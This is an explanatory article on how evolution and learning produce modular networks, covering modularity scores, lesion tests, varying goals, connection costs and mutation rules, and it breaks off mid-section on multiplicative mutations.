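# When learning and evolution produce modular structure

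## What is a module, and how is modularity measured?

Modularity is the degree to which a system consists of parts that work almost independently of one another. Engineers design machines and software this way so that they can repair or replace one part without changing the rest. Evolution and machine learning involve no such planning, yet some of the networks they produce are also modular, though most are not. Biologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have tried for decades to find out which conditions lead to modular networks. Their answers depend a good deal on how they define a module and how they measure modularity.

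A network is a set of nodes with connections between them. In a gene network the nodes are genes, and a connection means that the product of one gene changes the activity of another. In a neural network, biological or artificial, the nodes are neurons (also called units). Each connection in an artificial network has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit excites or inhibits the next. A unit adds up its weighted inputs, passes the sum through a simple function and sends the result on.

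Researchers obtain such networks mainly in two ways. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random networks and scores each one on a task. It keeps the best (selection), copies them with small random changes such as a new connection or a different weight (mutation), and repeats this over many generations. Gradient descent adjusts a single network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. At each step, it calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, then shifts all the weights a little in that direction. Neither procedure explicitly aims for modules, so if they appear, something in the task, the penalties or the starting point must favour them.

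Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, made the idea of "almost independent" parts precise and called it near-decomposability. In a nearly decomposable system, each part behaves in the short run approximately as if the others were not there, and in the long run depends on the others only through some aggregate of their behaviour. Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between the rooms and poor insulation between the cubicles inside each room. If the temperatures start out uneven, they even out within each room in hours but take days to even out between rooms. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the building's temperatures will change. Simon pointed out that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, although many in nature are. He argued that this is because complex systems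 evolve much faster when they can build on stable intermediate forms.

### Structure and function

Simon's definition concerns behaviour over time. Work on networks usually distinguishes two other notions, structural and functional modularity. A network is structurally modular if its nodes form groups with dense connections within them and few between them. It is functionally modular if different functions depend on separable parts, so that damage can remove one function and spare another.

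A network can be modular in structure but not in function, or in function but not in structure. For example, a network that performs two tasks might consist of two tightly connected groups of neurons with only a few links between them. If each group receives all the inputs and does half of the work on both tasks, only the structure is modular. Function alone is modular in a single layer where every neuron receives the same inputs and sends its output to the same places, but a cue silences one half of the layer during task A and the other half during task B. Damage to one half then disrupts only one task, even though the connections don't separate the layer into groups.

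### Counting connections

Most studies measure structural modularity with a score called Q, which the physicists Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004. The score applies to a particular division of the nodes into groups. It is the share of connections that lie inside the groups, minus the share that one would expect there by chance:

Q = Σ [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

The sum runs over the groups. L is the number of connections in the whole network, l is the number inside the group, and d is the group's degree sum, found by adding up the number of connections at each of its nodes. The squared term, (d/2L)², is approximately the chance that both ends of a connection would fall in the group if ends were paired at random, since L connections have 2L ends and d of them are in the group.

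Two triangles joined by one edge form a network of six nodes and seven edges. Each triangle has 3 internal edges. Two of its nodes have two edges and the third has three, so its degree sum is 7. With each triangle as its own group, each contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², and Q = 2(3/7 − 1/4), about 0.36. If one of the two nodes on the bridge moves into the other group, Q drops to about 0.12, and if all six nodes form one group, Q is 0. When researchers give a network's Q without naming a division, they mean the highest Q of any division. Computers have to search for it with approximate methods, because the number of possible divisions grows exponentially with the size of the network.

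Even a perfect division scores below 1. Béna and Goodman (2025) note in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* that the maximum score for g groups of equal size is 1 − 1/g. This is 0.5 for two groups and 0.9 for ten, so the raw scores of a network with two modules and a network with ten are not comparable.

A more serious problem is that networks without any design can score high. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (2004), studied random graphs, in which every pair of nodes has the same probability of a connection. With 200 nodes and a probability of 0.02, each node has about four connections. A typical division of such a graph into seven equal groups would put about 8 connections inside each group. But there are so many possible divisions that, by chance, one of them usually has about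 36 inside each group. Searching for the highest Q finds this division and gives the random graph a Q of about one half, well above that of the two triangles.

The effect is strongest in sparse graphs, which have few connections per node. For a random graph with S nodes and connection probability p, Guimerà and colleagues approximate Q as (1 − 2/√S)(2/pS)^(2/3), where pS is the average number of connections per node. With 200 nodes, doubling the connections per node from four to eight lowers Q from about 0.54 to 0.34. Any process that deletes connections will therefore tend to raise Q, even if it does nothing to organise the graph. Arrangement in space has a similar effect. A chain of S nodes, each linked to its two neighbours, scores 1 − 2/√S, or 0.8 for 100 nodes, although there is no natural place to divide it.

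Guimerà and colleagues concluded that researchers should always compare a network's Q with that of random graphs. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon, who evolved logic circuits under changing goals, built such a comparison into their score:

Qm = (Qreal − Qrand) / (Qmax − Qrand)

Here Qreal is the network's own Q, Qrand is the average Q of randomised networks in which every node keeps its number of connections, and Qmax is the highest Q possible for a network whose nodes have those numbers of connections. Qm is 0 when the network is no more modular than its randomised versions and 1 when it is as modular as it could be. In a hypothetical network with a Q of 0.5, a randomised average of 0.4 and a maximum of 0.8, Qm is only 0.25, even though a Q of 0.5 may look fairly modular. The normalisation removes most of the increase in Q that comes from sparseness alone, but Qm still depends on Q and on a search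 for the best division.

It therefore inherits another fault of Q: the search can miss small modules. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection* (2007), demonstrated this on a ring of 30 groups. Each group has five nodes, all connected to one another, and a single connection joins each group to the next. The 30 groups are the obvious modules, but dividing the network into them scores 0.876, while merging neighbouring groups into pairs scores higher, at 0.888.

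This happens because of the chance term in Q. Each group of five has a degree sum of 22 and the network has L = 330 connections, so the number of connections expected by chance between any two groups is 22 × 22/660, or about 0.73. A single real connection exceeds that, so merging two connected groups raises Q. In a larger network the expected number is smaller, and maximizing Q merges larger groups. Fortunato and Barthélemy put the threshold for groups with this minimal contact at √(L/2) internal connections. That is about 12.8 in the ring, where each group has only 10, and it would be about 700 in a network with a million connections. Where the groups share more connections with their surroundings, the limit can rise as high as a quarter of all the connections in the network. Real networks usually contain modules of very different sizes, so many small ones may go undetected, according to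 *Community detection in graphs* (2009). A partial remedy is to test whether each detected module divides further when examined on its own.

Even when researchers build the modules by hand and know where they are, they can infer little about function from a high Q. Béna and Goodman constructed networks from two groups of 25 neurons, with dense connections within each group and a fraction p of the possible connections between them. Each group received an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to report one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if one was odd and one was even. In principle, then, each group could recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit of information. Béna and Goodman tested for specialisation in three ways: they tried to read each digit from each group's activity, they removed one group and measured how much performance fell,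 and they checked how much a group's activity depended on each digit.

All three tests showed only weak specialisation even when Q was above 0.4, and specialisation rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum of 0.5. In this design, Q equals (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)), where p is the fraction of possible cross-connections that are present. A Q of 0.4 therefore still leaves a ninth of them in place, about 70 in each direction, for a message that needs only one bit. The network is small and the task artificial, but the setting should have favoured specialisation, so the result is a reason for caution when inferring function from connectivity.

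### Testing function by damage

The more direct test of functional modularity is to damage a part and see what fails. Neuropsychologists, who study the effects of brain injury on behaviour, look for a double dissociation: damage to part A impairs only function A, and damage to part B impairs only function B. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example. Patients with lesions in Broca's area have trouble producing speech, while patients with lesions in Wernicke's area have trouble understanding it. Either result alone would prove little. If an injury impairs only speech production, production may be the harder task, which any injury would affect first. The opposite pattern after a different injury rules out that explanation.

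Double dissociation has also been criticized as evidence of modules. In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut trained a network to get from the written form of words to their meanings. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they made better use of the network's recurrent connections (which form loops) and depended less on its feed-forward connections (which run in one direction). Damaging the feed-forward connections impaired abstract words more, and damaging the recurrent connections impaired concrete words more. *Commentary on Thomas* observes that this result would usually count as evidence of separate modules for concrete and abstract words, although Plaut had not built any. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports apparent double dissociations in a network with only one route and one mechanism. It explains them as the tails of a bell curve, because a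 few of many damaged networks will by chance lose a lot on one task and little on the other. *Systemic neuropsychology* likewise treats a double dissociation as something that a distributed system can produce without separable components.

Not all of these objections apply equally to artificial networks. A neuropsychologist can study only the injuries that patients happen to have, but a computer scientist can choose a lesion in advance and repeat it across many networks and new data, which largely rules out extreme results that arise by chance. Plaut's result survives repetition because the two sets of connections did contribute unequally to the two kinds of words. It shows that a relative deficit is weaker evidence than a clean one, so the size of the effect matters.

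*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) measures that size with an index. The index is the smaller of the two intended losses minus the larger of the two unintended ones, or 0 if the result is negative. Suppose removing part A lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on task A and 10 on task B, while removing part B lowers it by 50 points on task B and 20 on task A. The index is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. A perfect double dissociation would bring it close to 1.

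### Neurons or directions

All of these tests assume that the experimenter knows which part to remove. The obvious candidates are sets of neurons, but neurons often show mixed selectivity, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated variables or tasks. Saha and colleagues argue that a network can have modules even if its neurons show mixed selectivity, which many researchers have taken as a sign that it has none. They tested the idea on recurrent, vision and language networks.

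Two neurons are enough to show why. Suppose that a network has to keep track of two unrelated quantities, a and b, and that its two neurons have the activities

h₁ = (a − b)/√2 and h₂ = (a + b)/√2.

Both neurons respond equally strongly to a and to b. Later stages of the network recover a as (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and b as (h₂ − h₁)/√2. If an experimenter silences the first neuron, both calculations give (a + b)/2. With a = 3 and b = 1, the network outputs 2 for each. Silencing the second neuron also corrupts both quantities. An experimenter who tests one neuron at a time will therefore find mixed selectivity and no dissociation.

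The joint activity of the two neurons is a point on a plane, with h₁ on one axis and h₂ on the other. The quantity a runs along one diagonal and b along the other, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes a and b the new coordinates. An experimenter can then set the a coordinate to zero, rotate back, and feed the result to the rest of the network. Both neurons change their activity, and neither becomes inactive unless b is zero, but the network loses a and keeps b. Doing the same to the other coordinate removes only b. The two directions therefore show a complete double dissociation, although they involve the same neurons and no neuron in the network is specialised.

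The general version has many neurons, and each function may occupy several directions, which together form a subspace. Saha and colleagues look for a linear map that turns the list of activities into three blocks of coordinates: one for function A, one for function B and one for everything else the network represents. They distinguish three levels of modularity according to how much freedom the map needs.

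- At the unit level, the map may only reorder the neurons. It succeeds if the functions already sit in different neurons.
- At the orthogonal level, the map may rotate the space of activities, which preserves all lengths and angles. The two-neuron network above is modular at this level and not at the unit level.
- At the linear level, the map may also stretch and skew the space, provided that it is invertible and the stretching stays within a bound.

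The levels are nested, since every reordering is a length-preserving map and every length-preserving map is invertible. The linear level matters when the directions for a and b are not at right angles. If they are 60 degrees apart, no rotation can turn them into separate coordinates, but a mild skew can. The bound is on the condition number, the ratio of the map's greatest stretch to its smallest. Separating two directions 60 degrees apart requires a ratio of only about 1.7. At 1 degree the ratio would have to be about 115, and the map would magnify any noise in the activities along with the signal, so it would make little sense to call the two functions separate.

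A search over so many possible maps might still find a division that fits the training examples by chance. Saha and colleagues therefore count a division as modular only if removing each subspace produces a double dissociation on data the search did not use.

Neuron-level modularity has two advantages that subspace-level modularity lacks. If each function has its own neurons, a later stage that needs one function can connect to those neurons alone, which saves wiring, and a lesion in one place spares the functions of neurons elsewhere. Subspace-level modularity does let someone who knows the map remove or alter one computation without disturbing the other. Q cannot detect this kind of modularity because it is calculated only from nodes and connections. In the two-neuron network, both neurons need connections to both inputs and both outputs, so the division into a path for a and a path for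 b has a Q of exactly 0.

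## Do changing goals make evolved networks modular?

*Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) describes changing goals as a leading explanation for why evolved networks become modular. Each new goal must be a different combination of the same subgoals, a pattern biologists call modularly varying goals. Kashtan gives the examples of eating, moving and mating, basic functions that an organism may need at different times and in different combinations. An organism with a separate module for each function could adapt to a new combination by rewiring a few links without changing the modules.

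Kashtan and Alon published the first experiments on this idea in 2005, in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*. They simulated the evolution of logic circuits and small neural networks.

### Circuits that alternate between two goals

The circuits consisted of NAND gates. A NAND gate has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 if both are 1 and 1 otherwise. Any logic function can be built from such gates, so evolution only has to find the right wiring. The circuits had four inputs, and the goal was to compute

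G₁ = (x XOR y) AND (z XOR w),

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A circuit's fitness was the share of the 16 possible inputs for which it gave the right answer. In one version of the experiment, this goal never changed. In the other, it alternated every 20 generations with

G₂ = (x XOR y) OR (z XOR w).

Kashtan and Alon ran each version 50 times. With the fixed goal, 36 runs found a perfect circuit, typically after about 9,000 generations. These circuits had a Qm of 0.12, close to the 0 of randomised networks. When the goal alternated every 20 generations, all 50 runs found a perfect circuit, and they did so about six times as fast, typically after about 1,400 generations. These circuits had a Qm of 0.54.

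The circuits that evolved under alternating goals had three modules. One computed x XOR y, another computed z XOR w, and the third combined the results. The solutions to G₁ and G₂ differed by only two connections, so a population could adapt to each change of goal with very few mutations.

Changing two connections can be enough to switch the third module from OR to AND. Let p and q be the outputs of the two XOR modules, and let the third module have three NAND gates, two that read p and q and a final one that combines their outputs. If the first gate receives p on both inputs and the second receives q on both, they output NOT p and NOT q, and the final gate outputs p OR q. If one input of the first gate moves from p to q, and one input of the second moves from q to p, both gates output p NAND q. The final gate inverts this to p AND q, and the XOR modules are unchanged.

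The neural networks had to recognise patterns on an artificial retina four pixels wide and two high. Certain patterns on the left or right half counted as objects. The fixed goal was to report whether there was an object on both sides, and the alternative goal was to report whether there was one on either side. Qm was 0.15 under the fixed goal and 0.35 when the goals alternated. The increase was about half as large as in the circuits.

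Two controls showed that the goals have to share subgoals and keep changing for modularity to evolve and persist. When the goals alternated but had no subgoals in common, no modules appeared. According to a review, *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012), such random changes also sped up evolution less than changes between goals with shared subgoals. In the second control, Kashtan and Alon took circuits that were already modular and held their goal fixed, with a slight pressure for small size, and the modularity disappeared within tens of generations.

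### Why a fixed goal does not produce modules

Under a fixed goal, a modular circuit has no advantage over a non-modular one that gives the same answers, and it may even be at a disadvantage. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) compares a non-modular circuit of 10 gates that evolved under a fixed goal with a modular one of 11 gates that evolved under alternating goals.

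Size can't be the whole explanation, because a modular circuit built only for G₁ would also need just 10 gates, four for each XOR and two for the AND. The more important reason is that non-modular solutions far outnumber modular ones, so a blind search is much more likely to find one. Kashtan and colleagues add that even populations that start with modules lose them. There are so many possible connections between modules that evolution almost always finds one that raises fitness a little, and each such connection makes the circuit less modular.

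The retina task provides direct evidence that good solutions need not be modular. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, searched for the best-performing network at every combination of modularity and wiring cost. They found networks with perfect performance throughout the range, including many with high wiring cost and low modularity. Selection for performance alone does not favor any of these networks over the others.

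When goals alternate, a network that needs many mutations after every switch will lose to one that needs few. Kashtan and Alon suggested that repeated switching guides the population towards a region where good solutions to the two goals lie close together, and that this region seems to consist of modular networks. Switching can also move a population away from a local maximum, which is an imperfect network that any single mutation would make worse.

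Alternating between goals speeds up evolution more when the goals are harder. In later simulations of logic circuits that Kashtan and colleagues summarise, the speed-up grew roughly as the 0.7th power of the time that evolution needed under a fixed goal. A goal that takes ten times as long as another when fixed would therefore have about five times the speed-up from alternation.

### A model that can be solved exactly

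Simulations show that the effect occurs, but they don't prove why. The 2009 model replaces the circuit with something simple enough to solve on paper: a matrix A that turns a list of N input numbers, v, into a list of N outputs, Av. The inputs could be the amounts of N nutrients around a cell, and the outputs the activity of the genes that process them. A goal consists of k input lists, each with a desired output list u. The fitness of a matrix is its benefit minus its cost:

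F(A) = F₀ − Σ ‖Av − u‖² − ε Σ aᵢⱼ²

F₀ is the greatest possible benefit. The first sum runs over the k pairs of the goal and measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The second sum is the burden of producing and maintaining the system, which grows with the squares of the matrix entries. ε is small because correct outputs matter much more than reducing this burden. Evolution is an uphill climb in which each entry changes at a rate proportional to the slope of F.

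A matrix is modular in this model if its non-zero entries form separate blocks along the diagonal. Each group of outputs then depends only on its own group of inputs.

Suppose a network has two inputs and two outputs, and the goal G₁ is to turn the input (1, 1) into the output (1, 1). The first output is a₁₁ + a₁₂, so any two entries that add up to 1 give the right answer. The modular choice is 1 and 0, whose squares sum to 1. The sum of squares is smallest when both entries are ½, which gives ½. The same is true of the second row, so the penalty, ε times the sum of all the squared entries, is 2ε for the modular matrix and ε for the matrix whose entries are all ½. If G₁ stays fixed, evolution therefore ends at a matrix in which every output depends on both inputs.

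Let G₂ be the goal of turning (1, −1) into (1, −1). The first output is now a₁₁ − a₁₂, which must equal 1. The solution with the smallest entries is again non-modular, with a₁₁ = ½ and a₁₂ = −½. Only the modular solution, a₁₁ = 1 and a₁₂ = 0, satisfies both goals.

If the two goals alternate quickly and take up equal time, what matters is their average fitness. For the first row, the part of the average that depends on the entries is

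−(a₁₁ − 1)² − a₁₂² − ε(a₁₁² + a₁₂²).

This is highest when a₁₂ = 0 and a₁₁ = 1/(1 + ε), which is almost 1. The population never faces both goals at once, but each switch pulls the matrix towards the current goal's solutions, and the modular matrix is the only solution the two goals share.

The model also explains a difference in speed. Under G₁ alone, the entries quickly reach the line a₁₁ + a₁₂ = 1, where the output is correct, at a rate of 2(2 + ε) in suitable units of time. They then move along the line towards the lowest-cost point at a rate of only 2ε, because points on the line differ only in cost. When the goals alternate quickly, the slope is steep in every direction and the rate is 2(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, this is about 100 times as fast as the movement along the line.

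The speed-up in the model differs somewhat from the one in the simulations, which measured the time to the first perfect solution. In the model, a population with a fixed goal reaches correct outputs quickly, then searches slowly for the way to produce them that uses the fewest resources. Kashtan and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no complex landscape of plateaus and local maxima, which would slow evolution under a fixed goal even more. The model is therefore better evidence about where evolution ends up than about how long it takes to solve a hard problem.

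### Which changes have this effect?

The same reasoning works for larger matrices. A goal with k independent input-output pairs leaves N − k directions in which the matrix can change without affecting the outputs, and the matrix moves slowly in these directions. Several goals together can supply enough pairs to remove all of these directions. The matrix then moves quickly towards the one solution that all the goals share.

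Whether that solution is modular depends on the goals. If a single modular (block) matrix satisfies all of them, evolution finds it. Two goals chosen at random usually have no common solution, and the matrix wanders around a point that is poor for both, which Kashtan and colleagues call evolutionary confusion. In unusual cases, non-modular goals share a non-modular solution, and alternating between them leads quickly to it. In this model, therefore, changing goals produce modules only when the goals share a modular solution.

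The goals don't have to share exactly the same modules. In one version of the model, the ideal blocks for the two goals differ by a small amount η. The matrix first becomes modular, then moves back and forth between the two nearby solutions. This version is closer to the logic circuits, which also had to change a little after every switch.

The rate of switching also matters. If a goal lasts longer than about 1/ε time units, the matrix can drift to the low-penalty non-modular solution before the next switch. If the ideal blocks differ, each goal must also last long enough for the matrix to cover the distance between them, which takes about η/r, where r is the rate of evolution. Between these limits, the model shows a speed-up over a wide range of switching times. Once the goals stop changing, modularity decays over about 1/ε time units.

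Because the basic model is linear, one matrix could satisfy both G₁ and G₂, and a population that faced both goals at once would find the same modular matrix. A logic circuit can't satisfy both the AND and OR goals, because when x XOR y is true and z XOR w is false, the AND goal requires an output of 0 and the OR goal requires 1. The model explains how several goals can jointly determine a modular solution, but it doesn't show that having to readapt will make a nonlinear network modular.

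### Adding new goals while keeping the old ones

Many biological modules seem to persist without such fluctuations. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, mention the genes that set up the segments of a fly's body, and consider it unlikely that the demands on those segments still change in a modular way. They propose that modules arise when a network has to learn something new without losing what it could already do, as happens when a new cell type or organ evolves.

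Their simulated networks had 10 genes and started with 20 random interactions. Each gene is either active (+1) or inactive (−1). The effect of gene j on gene i, written aᵢⱼ, is 1 for activation, −1 for repression and 0 if there is none. At every step,

sᵢ becomes +1 if Σ aᵢⱼsⱼ > 0, and −1 otherwise.

Selection favoured networks that settled into a target pattern of activity and returned to it after a disturbance. To measure this, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner started each network 500 times from versions of the target in which every gene had a 15% chance of being flipped.

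Two hundred populations of gene networks evolved for 500 generations towards pattern I, and then for 1,500 generations towards both pattern I and a new pattern II. Five genes had the same state in both patterns and five had opposite states. Modularity increased in most of the populations. In one example, Q rose from 0.18 to 0.39, and the normalised score rose from −0.1 to 0.7. This score is not comparable with the Qm of the logic circuits, because its upper reference point is the most modular of 1,000 random networks, not the highest value possible. The increase lasted for at least 10,000 further generations, although the goals no longer changed. Populations that had to produce only pattern I did not become more modular.

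Genes that kept their state across the patterns tended to fall into one module, and genes that switched tended to fall into another. The update rule shows why connections between the two sets are harmful. If gene j switches between the patterns and gene i does not, the term aᵢⱼsⱼ changes sign, so a connection that helps gene i hold its state in one pattern works against that state in the other. In the reverse direction, a gene that never switches always pushes a switching gene toward the same state, although that gene needs to take opposite states in the two patterns.

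Consistent with this account, modularity did not increase in a further control where all 10 genes had opposite states in the two patterns, even though every population evolved networks that could produce both. In this model, flipping every gene reverses the sign of each gene's summed input, so a network that is stable in one pattern is nearly always stable in the opposite pattern too. The patterns must partly overlap to create a conflict that separating the network into modules can resolve.

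Adding a third pattern, which split the genes into more, smaller groups, raised modularity again and increased the number of modules. The modules also made some later changes easier. Populations that had evolved three patterns acquired a fourth much faster when it recombined the states of existing modules than when it was random.

With modularly varying goals, a network's genes have to change after each switch, and selection favors modular networks because they need fewer mutations. In Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's simulations, however, the same genes must produce all the patterns, and modularity helps by reducing interference between them. They point out that their explanation could also apply to bacteria in changing environments, since bacteria often respond by switching genes on and off without mutating. The greater modularity of such bacteria would then not be specific evidence for modularly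 varying goals.

### Attempts to reproduce the effect

Clune and colleagues studied the retina task with their own evolutionary algorithm and also found that alternating goals produced modular networks. At its strongest, alternation raised modularity about as much as a connection cost did under a fixed goal. The connection cost gave a Q of 0.42, compared with 0.18 for selection on performance alone. Combining the two pressures raised modularity further. Alternation had much less effect when the goals changed slowly, as the 2009 model would predict.

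Clune and colleagues are nonetheless cautious about how general the effect is. They note that earlier attempts to evolve modular neural networks had failed unless researchers used carefully constructed varying goals, learning during the network's lifetime or mutations strongly biased towards modules. They add that nobody knows how many natural environments change in a modular way, or whether they change often enough.

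In 2022 a small team of newcomers to AI safety research made a less formal attempt to repeat the retina experiment and failed. The networks they evolved were just as non-modular under alternating goals as under a fixed one, across a range of mutation rates, population sizes and selection methods. However, the team did not use Kashtan and Alon's selection method or try the logic circuits. This failure doesn't refute the effect, since Clune and colleagues did find it, but an effect that disappears when the selection method changes is a weaker candidate for a general cause of modularity.

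The team suspected that two goals are too few. If the same switch happens hundreds of times, evolution may find a pair of non-modular networks that happen to differ by only a few connections. Such a pair would handle the familiar switch as well as a modular network, or even better, but would have no advantage with a new combination. The remedy would be to draw each goal from a large set of combinations and almost never repeat one. This explanation is plausible, but the team had not tested it. Its algorithm may instead have been unable to find the modular solutions.

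All of these simulations used mutation and selection. Gradient descent adjusts every weight at once, so a network that needs changes in many places is not necessarily slow to adapt. But the theory applies directly to gradient descent in one simple case. The uphill climb in the 2009 model is mathematically the same as gradient descent on the squared error of a single-layer linear network, with a penalty on the squared weights. Such a network would also become modular if its training alternated between G₁ and G₂.

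There is little evidence about deeper networks. One small experiment used images of two handwritten digits side by side. Some networks learned to output the sum of the two digits, x + y. Others had to output ax + by, where a and b were random non-zero integers between −8 and 8 that changed every 10 passes through the training data. For the last 10 of 100 passes, a and b were both 1, so all the networks finished on the same task. The experimenter then replaced one digit in the image and measured how much the network's activity changed, relative to the overall size of that activity. In a modular network, activity in the part that handles the other digit should stay the same, so a smaller change suggests more modularity.

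The score averaged about 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with varying goals, roughly a fifth lower. Each average came from only about four runs, and one or two networks with varying goals failed to learn anything. The score is also an indirect measure of separation between the digits, because it would fall if varying goals only raised the level of activity that is the same for every image. The experimenter was not satisfied with the measure, and a double dissociation between the two digits would be more convincing.

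## Does a cost on connections make evolved networks modular?

A cost on connections can make evolved networks modular even if the goal never changes. An organism has to build its connections, maintain them and spend energy sending signals along them, and long connections delay the signals. Neuroscientists since Santiago Ramón y Cajal in 1899 have suggested that selection for lower wiring costs might produce modules as a side effect. Clune and colleagues tested this by simulating evolution with and without a connection cost.

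### The retina task with a fixed goal

The task was always to detect whether the eight-pixel retina had an object on both its left and right halves. A network's performance was the share of all 256 possible patterns it classified correctly. Populations of 1,000 networks evolved for 25,000 generations. Selection depended on performance alone in 50 runs, and on both performance and the cost of a network's connections in another 50.

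The cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, so doubling a connection's length quadrupled its contribution. The inputs and the output had fixed positions on a plane, and the program placed the nodes between them where they made the sum smallest. Performance mattered more than cost. To choose a parent, the algorithm picked two networks at random. Three-quarters of the time, it compared only their performance. The rest of the time, a network won outright if it was at least as good as the other on both performance and cost and better on at least one.

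The cost raised the median Q from 0.18 to 0.42. To see whether the modules matched the two halves of the task, Clune and colleagues split each network in two at the division with the highest Q. This division separated the left inputs from the right inputs in 56% of the runs with the cost and in none of the runs without it. In 39% of the runs with the cost, the network also had one node that always gave the correct answer for the left half and another that always did so for the right half. No network evolved without the cost had such a pair.

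The connection cost improved the networks' performance on the task, even though it was an extra demand. The median network was 100% correct with the cost and 98% correct without it. Clune and colleagues suggest that the cost helped because it left fewer connections for evolution to get right.

Networks that evolved with a connection cost also adapted faster. Clune and colleagues took 50 networks that performed perfectly from each treatment and changed the goal to reporting an object on either side. The networks from the cost treatment typically needed 3 generations to reach perfect performance again, and the others needed 65. When the researchers reversed the order of the two goals, the medians were 12 and about 220 generations.

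### Why the cheapest networks are modular

Clune and colleagues found perfect networks at nearly every combination of cost and modularity, but the range of modularity narrows at low cost. Below a cost of about 125, perfect networks become more modular as their cost falls, and those with the lowest cost are highly modular. Many runs with a cost on connections ended in this region, but no run without one did.

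This is partly because the right answer depends only on whether the left half contains an object and whether the right half does. A network therefore doesn't need connections from left pixels to nodes that process the right half. Such connections do no harm if they aren't penalized, but if they are, a network can reduce its penalty by dropping them.

Several controls make it unlikely that the result depends on the details of the cost. A cost on the number of connections, regardless of length, had much the same effect. Replacing the cost with a random number did not have this effect, so a second objective alone is not enough. Clune and colleagues also shuffled the positions of the inputs, because short connections might separate left from right by keeping neighbouring pixels together. Q was still 0.35, not significantly different from its value with the inputs in order.

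The effect also appeared in other tasks. When networks had to compute five separate XOR functions, nearly every run with the connection cost evolved a separate module for each function, while runs without the cost almost never did. Another research group evolved designs for communication networks on computer chips and found that a connection cost produced modules there too.

### Is it only sparsity?

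A connection cost removes connections, which tends to raise Q whatever the network does. Some of the increase from 0.18 to 0.42 may therefore be unrelated to the two halves of the task.

Clune and colleagues' own results suggest this. They evolved networks to detect whether any four of the eight pixels were on, a task with no separate parts, because it requires information from every pixel. The connection cost still raised Q significantly, though not as high as in the original task. They also generated random networks without testing them on any task, and those with lower connection costs tended to have a higher Q.

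Guimerà and colleagues' approximation gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Under it, a random graph of 20 nodes has a Q of about 0.22 with eight connections per node and about 0.35 with four. The approximation is crude for so few nodes, and the retina networks have layers, but sparsity could plausibly account for a large part of the increase. Normalising Q as Kashtan and Alon did would give a better estimate.

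Clune and colleagues also tried to evolve sparse networks without a cost on connections, by making mutations that remove a connection up to ten times as likely as mutations that add one. The networks stayed dense and non-modular, presumably because selection kept eliminating those that had lost a connection they needed. Biased mutation was therefore no substitute for the cost in this task. Since no sparse networks evolved, the experiment couldn't test the effect of sparsity by itself.

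The strongest evidence that the cost separates functions is the 39% of runs with a node for each half of the task, because this measure doesn't use Q. Sparsity may well be the cause here too. If a task has parts, solving each part separately and combining the answers is one of the ways to perform it with the fewest connections, so a shortage of connections will favour networks that do this. On a task without parts, the same shortage raises Q without separating functions. Even on the retina task, most runs with the cost did not produce a perfect pair of nodes, so a connection cost makes functional modules more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

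### Modules within modules

Large systems are often hierarchical, meaning that their modules consist of smaller modules. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, tested whether a connection cost can also produce hierarchy. Their main task had eight inputs, each 0 or 1. One way to solve it is to apply AND to each of the four neighbouring pairs of inputs, then XOR to each pair of results, then AND to the last two. Networks got credit only for the final answer and could reach it in any way.

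Mengistu and colleagues did 30 runs with the cost and 30 without. The cost counted in every comparison between networks, rather than in only a quarter of them. They also rewarded networks for behaving differently from the rest of the population, because without this reward evolution did not reliably find working networks, with or without a cost.

They scored hierarchy by how unequal the nodes are in influence. A node's influence depends on how many other nodes it can reach by following connections forward, with distant nodes counting for less. Networks that evolved with the cost had more hierarchy and a higher Q, and they solved more of the intermediate AND and XOR problems, meaning that the answer to each could be read from some node's output. Networks without the cost eventually performed about as well but tended to mix all the inputs in the first layer.

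Because Q and hierarchy were closely correlated, Mengistu and colleagues ran another treatment that kept the connection cost but also selected for low Q. These networks were no more modular than those selected for performance alone, but they were more hierarchical, solved more of the intermediate problems and adapted faster to a new task. A connection cost can lead a network to break a task into steps even when Q stays low. In the four-pixel task, by contrast, Q rose even though there were no parts to separate.

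The faster adaptation is harder to interpret. Mengistu and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity might explain some or all of it, because a sparse network has fewer connections to adjust. Sparsity could also explain some or all of the difference between 3 and 65 generations on the retina task. In both studies, the networks without a connection cost were denser as well as less modular, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effects of sparsity and modularity.

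### Mutations that multiply

Networks can also become sparse without a cost on connections, depending on how mutation changes the strength of a connection. Most simulations add a random number to the strength. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2013) argues that real mutations are closer to multiplying it by a random number. A mutation changes the energy with which two molecules bind, and the effects of several mutations on this energy roughly add. The strength of binding depends exponentially on the energy, so the effects on strength multiply.

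Their simplest example has two numbers, a and b, and every point on the line a + b = 1 has the maximum fitness. If mutations add to the numbers, the population spreads out along the line, but if they multiply the numbers, it gathers near the ends, where one number is close to 1 and the other close to 0.

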